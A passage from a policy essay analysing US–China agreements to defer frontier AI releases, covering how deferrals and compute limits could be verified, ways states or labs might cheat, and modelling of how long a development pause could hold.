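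Waiting is less of a disadvantage when both sides do it, because the leaders then keep their whole lead. But the agreement has to specify which event the wait delays. Moonshot promised K3's weights within 11 days of opening the model as an online service. If the wait began when the online service opened, Moonshot would have had to hold the weights for 19 more days. If the wait had to come before any public access, the online service would have been delayed too, as it is for an American closed model under review.

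Labs now release versions such as GLM-5.4 or K3.1 Pro every few weeks or months, and a lab could avoid the rule by calling each new model a small update. The governments could require a new test whenever a model's score rises by a set amount, but someone would first have to measure each update's score.

Finding evaluators whom both sides accept may be the hardest part. Asia Society finds that the United States, like China, has no institution clearly responsible for model evaluation and release decisions. Even if each government appointed one, OpenAI would not want Chinese officials to probe an unreleased model for hacking skills, and Beijing would object to Americans testing MiniMax's M4. More realistically, each country could test its own labs' models by a common method and exchange summaries, perhaps with observers from a third country. That requires much more trust than inspecting a finished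 product, but it builds directly on the exchange of methods that Bessent described.

A breach of a release deferral is easier to detect than a breach of almost any other AI agreement, because an early release is public. To check that a lab published the same open weights they tested, evaluators could record a digital fingerprint of the tested files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and compare it with the fingerprint of the published files. A company with a closed model could quietly replace it after the test, so evaluators would have to repeat some of their tests on the public service.

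Some cases would be harder to judge. Thieves might leak a model during the wait, or the lab might arrange a leak and blame thieves. A lab could also secretly give the model to its country's military or intelligence service. That would not break a rule about public release, but it would worry the other government more than most public releases would.

An agreement between the US and China would also leave out France and the UAE. Once Mistral or an Emirati lab could match the covered models, it could release its own as soon as the other labs began their deferral. The EU could require Mistral to follow the same rule, though this would need a new law. The US could ask the UAE to apply the rule to its labs in exchange for chips.

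### Verifying what labs do before release

Governments need much stronger checks if they want to limit training as well as release. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that inspectors have to confirm that a country uses its AI chips as declared and has no undeclared data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with an agreement. Chips could keep secure records of their own work, devices on the cables between chips could intercept data, and sensors could compare power use with declared activity. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage. These need little preparation, but they fail if everyone involved is loyal or frightened. The technical methods could eventually be more reliable, but a determined state could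 probably get around them today, because many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to cheat.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of staff and cannot cover the time between visits. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that rivals put human auditors in each other's labs. Most AI companies already save logs of their experiments and record employees' screens, which auditors could review. But auditors would also see what a rival most wants to copy, and American companies that accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models are unlikely to let Chinese auditors read their research logs.

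Inspectors, however thorough, can check only the places they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most concentrate on preventing cheating inside monitored data centres. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. Epoch AI's public survey of large data centres located only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Intelligence agencies can surely find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

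They also report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about 29 days and one of 10^26 in a little under ten months. A country could therefore hide a facility just below that size and train a model above the EU's threshold in about a month. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that monitoring of AI research has the same weakness, because running a finished model takes relatively few chips.

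Export controls may be the best place to test some of these methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists several, such as estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a trusted server, or asking a buyer at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. BIS needs ways to find diverted chips in Southeast Asia anyway, and governments could reuse the successful ones in a later agreement. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government also use its talks with China to prepare for verification.

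### How long a full pause could hold

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much more ambitious agreement, called Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. According to a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of AI chips, and the verification technology would take one or two years to develop.

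In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to ask how long such a pause could last. Both countries stop improving their AI models but keep installing chips. A country that cheats after two years has far more computing power than it had at the start, so it can advance faster, and the other has less time to notice and respond. Deterring a breach therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on. At some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries, and that country leaves.

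In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than the six-month gap because much of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, which stop arriving. The agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after about 19 months, which is less than a third of the five-year pause in Plan A.

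| Assumption in Gan's model | How long both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would not start |

Gan presents the exact months as an illustration, and they depend on assumptions that nobody can check, such as how much each government values safety and how quickly compute grows. The mechanism is more convincing, but it barely affects a 30-day release deferral because both countries continue to train models during the wait. A lab that broke the rule would gain about a month's head start with customers, but its rival could respond by releasing its own finished model the next day.

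### Whether rivals would wait

Many American officials assume that China would exploit any restraint. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance replied, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). The defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China is behind in models and hardware and would benefit from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. NIPP also objects to treating AI like a weapon that inspectors can count, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over chips, factories and talent.

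That is a serious objection to a long pause, which would depend on finding hidden chips. It is less persuasive against a short release deferral, because a Chinese lab that published early would reveal its breach immediately and inspectors would not have to count anything. NIPP's argument also implies that Chinese labs will publish as fast as they can, but that does not fit the recent behaviour of Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek.

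China has its own reasons to be careful with powerful open models. Its hospitals, banks and power companies also run flawed software, and criminals in China and abroad can download any model that a Chinese lab posts publicly. The Communist Party also dislikes technology it cannot control. The scholar Kyle Chan told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to improve many sectors of the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people in all areas (Chan (2026)). Delaying a frontier model by a month would do little harm to that aim.

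The United States has reasons to talk with China even if it does not trust China. Former officials told Chow that talks would give Washington useful information about Beijing's advances and weaknesses. Experts interviewed by Lim and Kok for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity because both countries are vulnerable.

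For now, the United States and China seem more likely to delay releases separately than to sign a treaty. American companies hold back closed models for review, and some Chinese labs hold back model weights because of their own tests or their government's export rules. The two kinds of delay overlap only partly, and either government could end the delays on its side at any time. As far as is publicly known, the Chinese labs have not let foreign evaluators test the models during these delays. A first agreement could provide for such testing, starting with models that testers in both countries consider dangerous in the hands of hackers.
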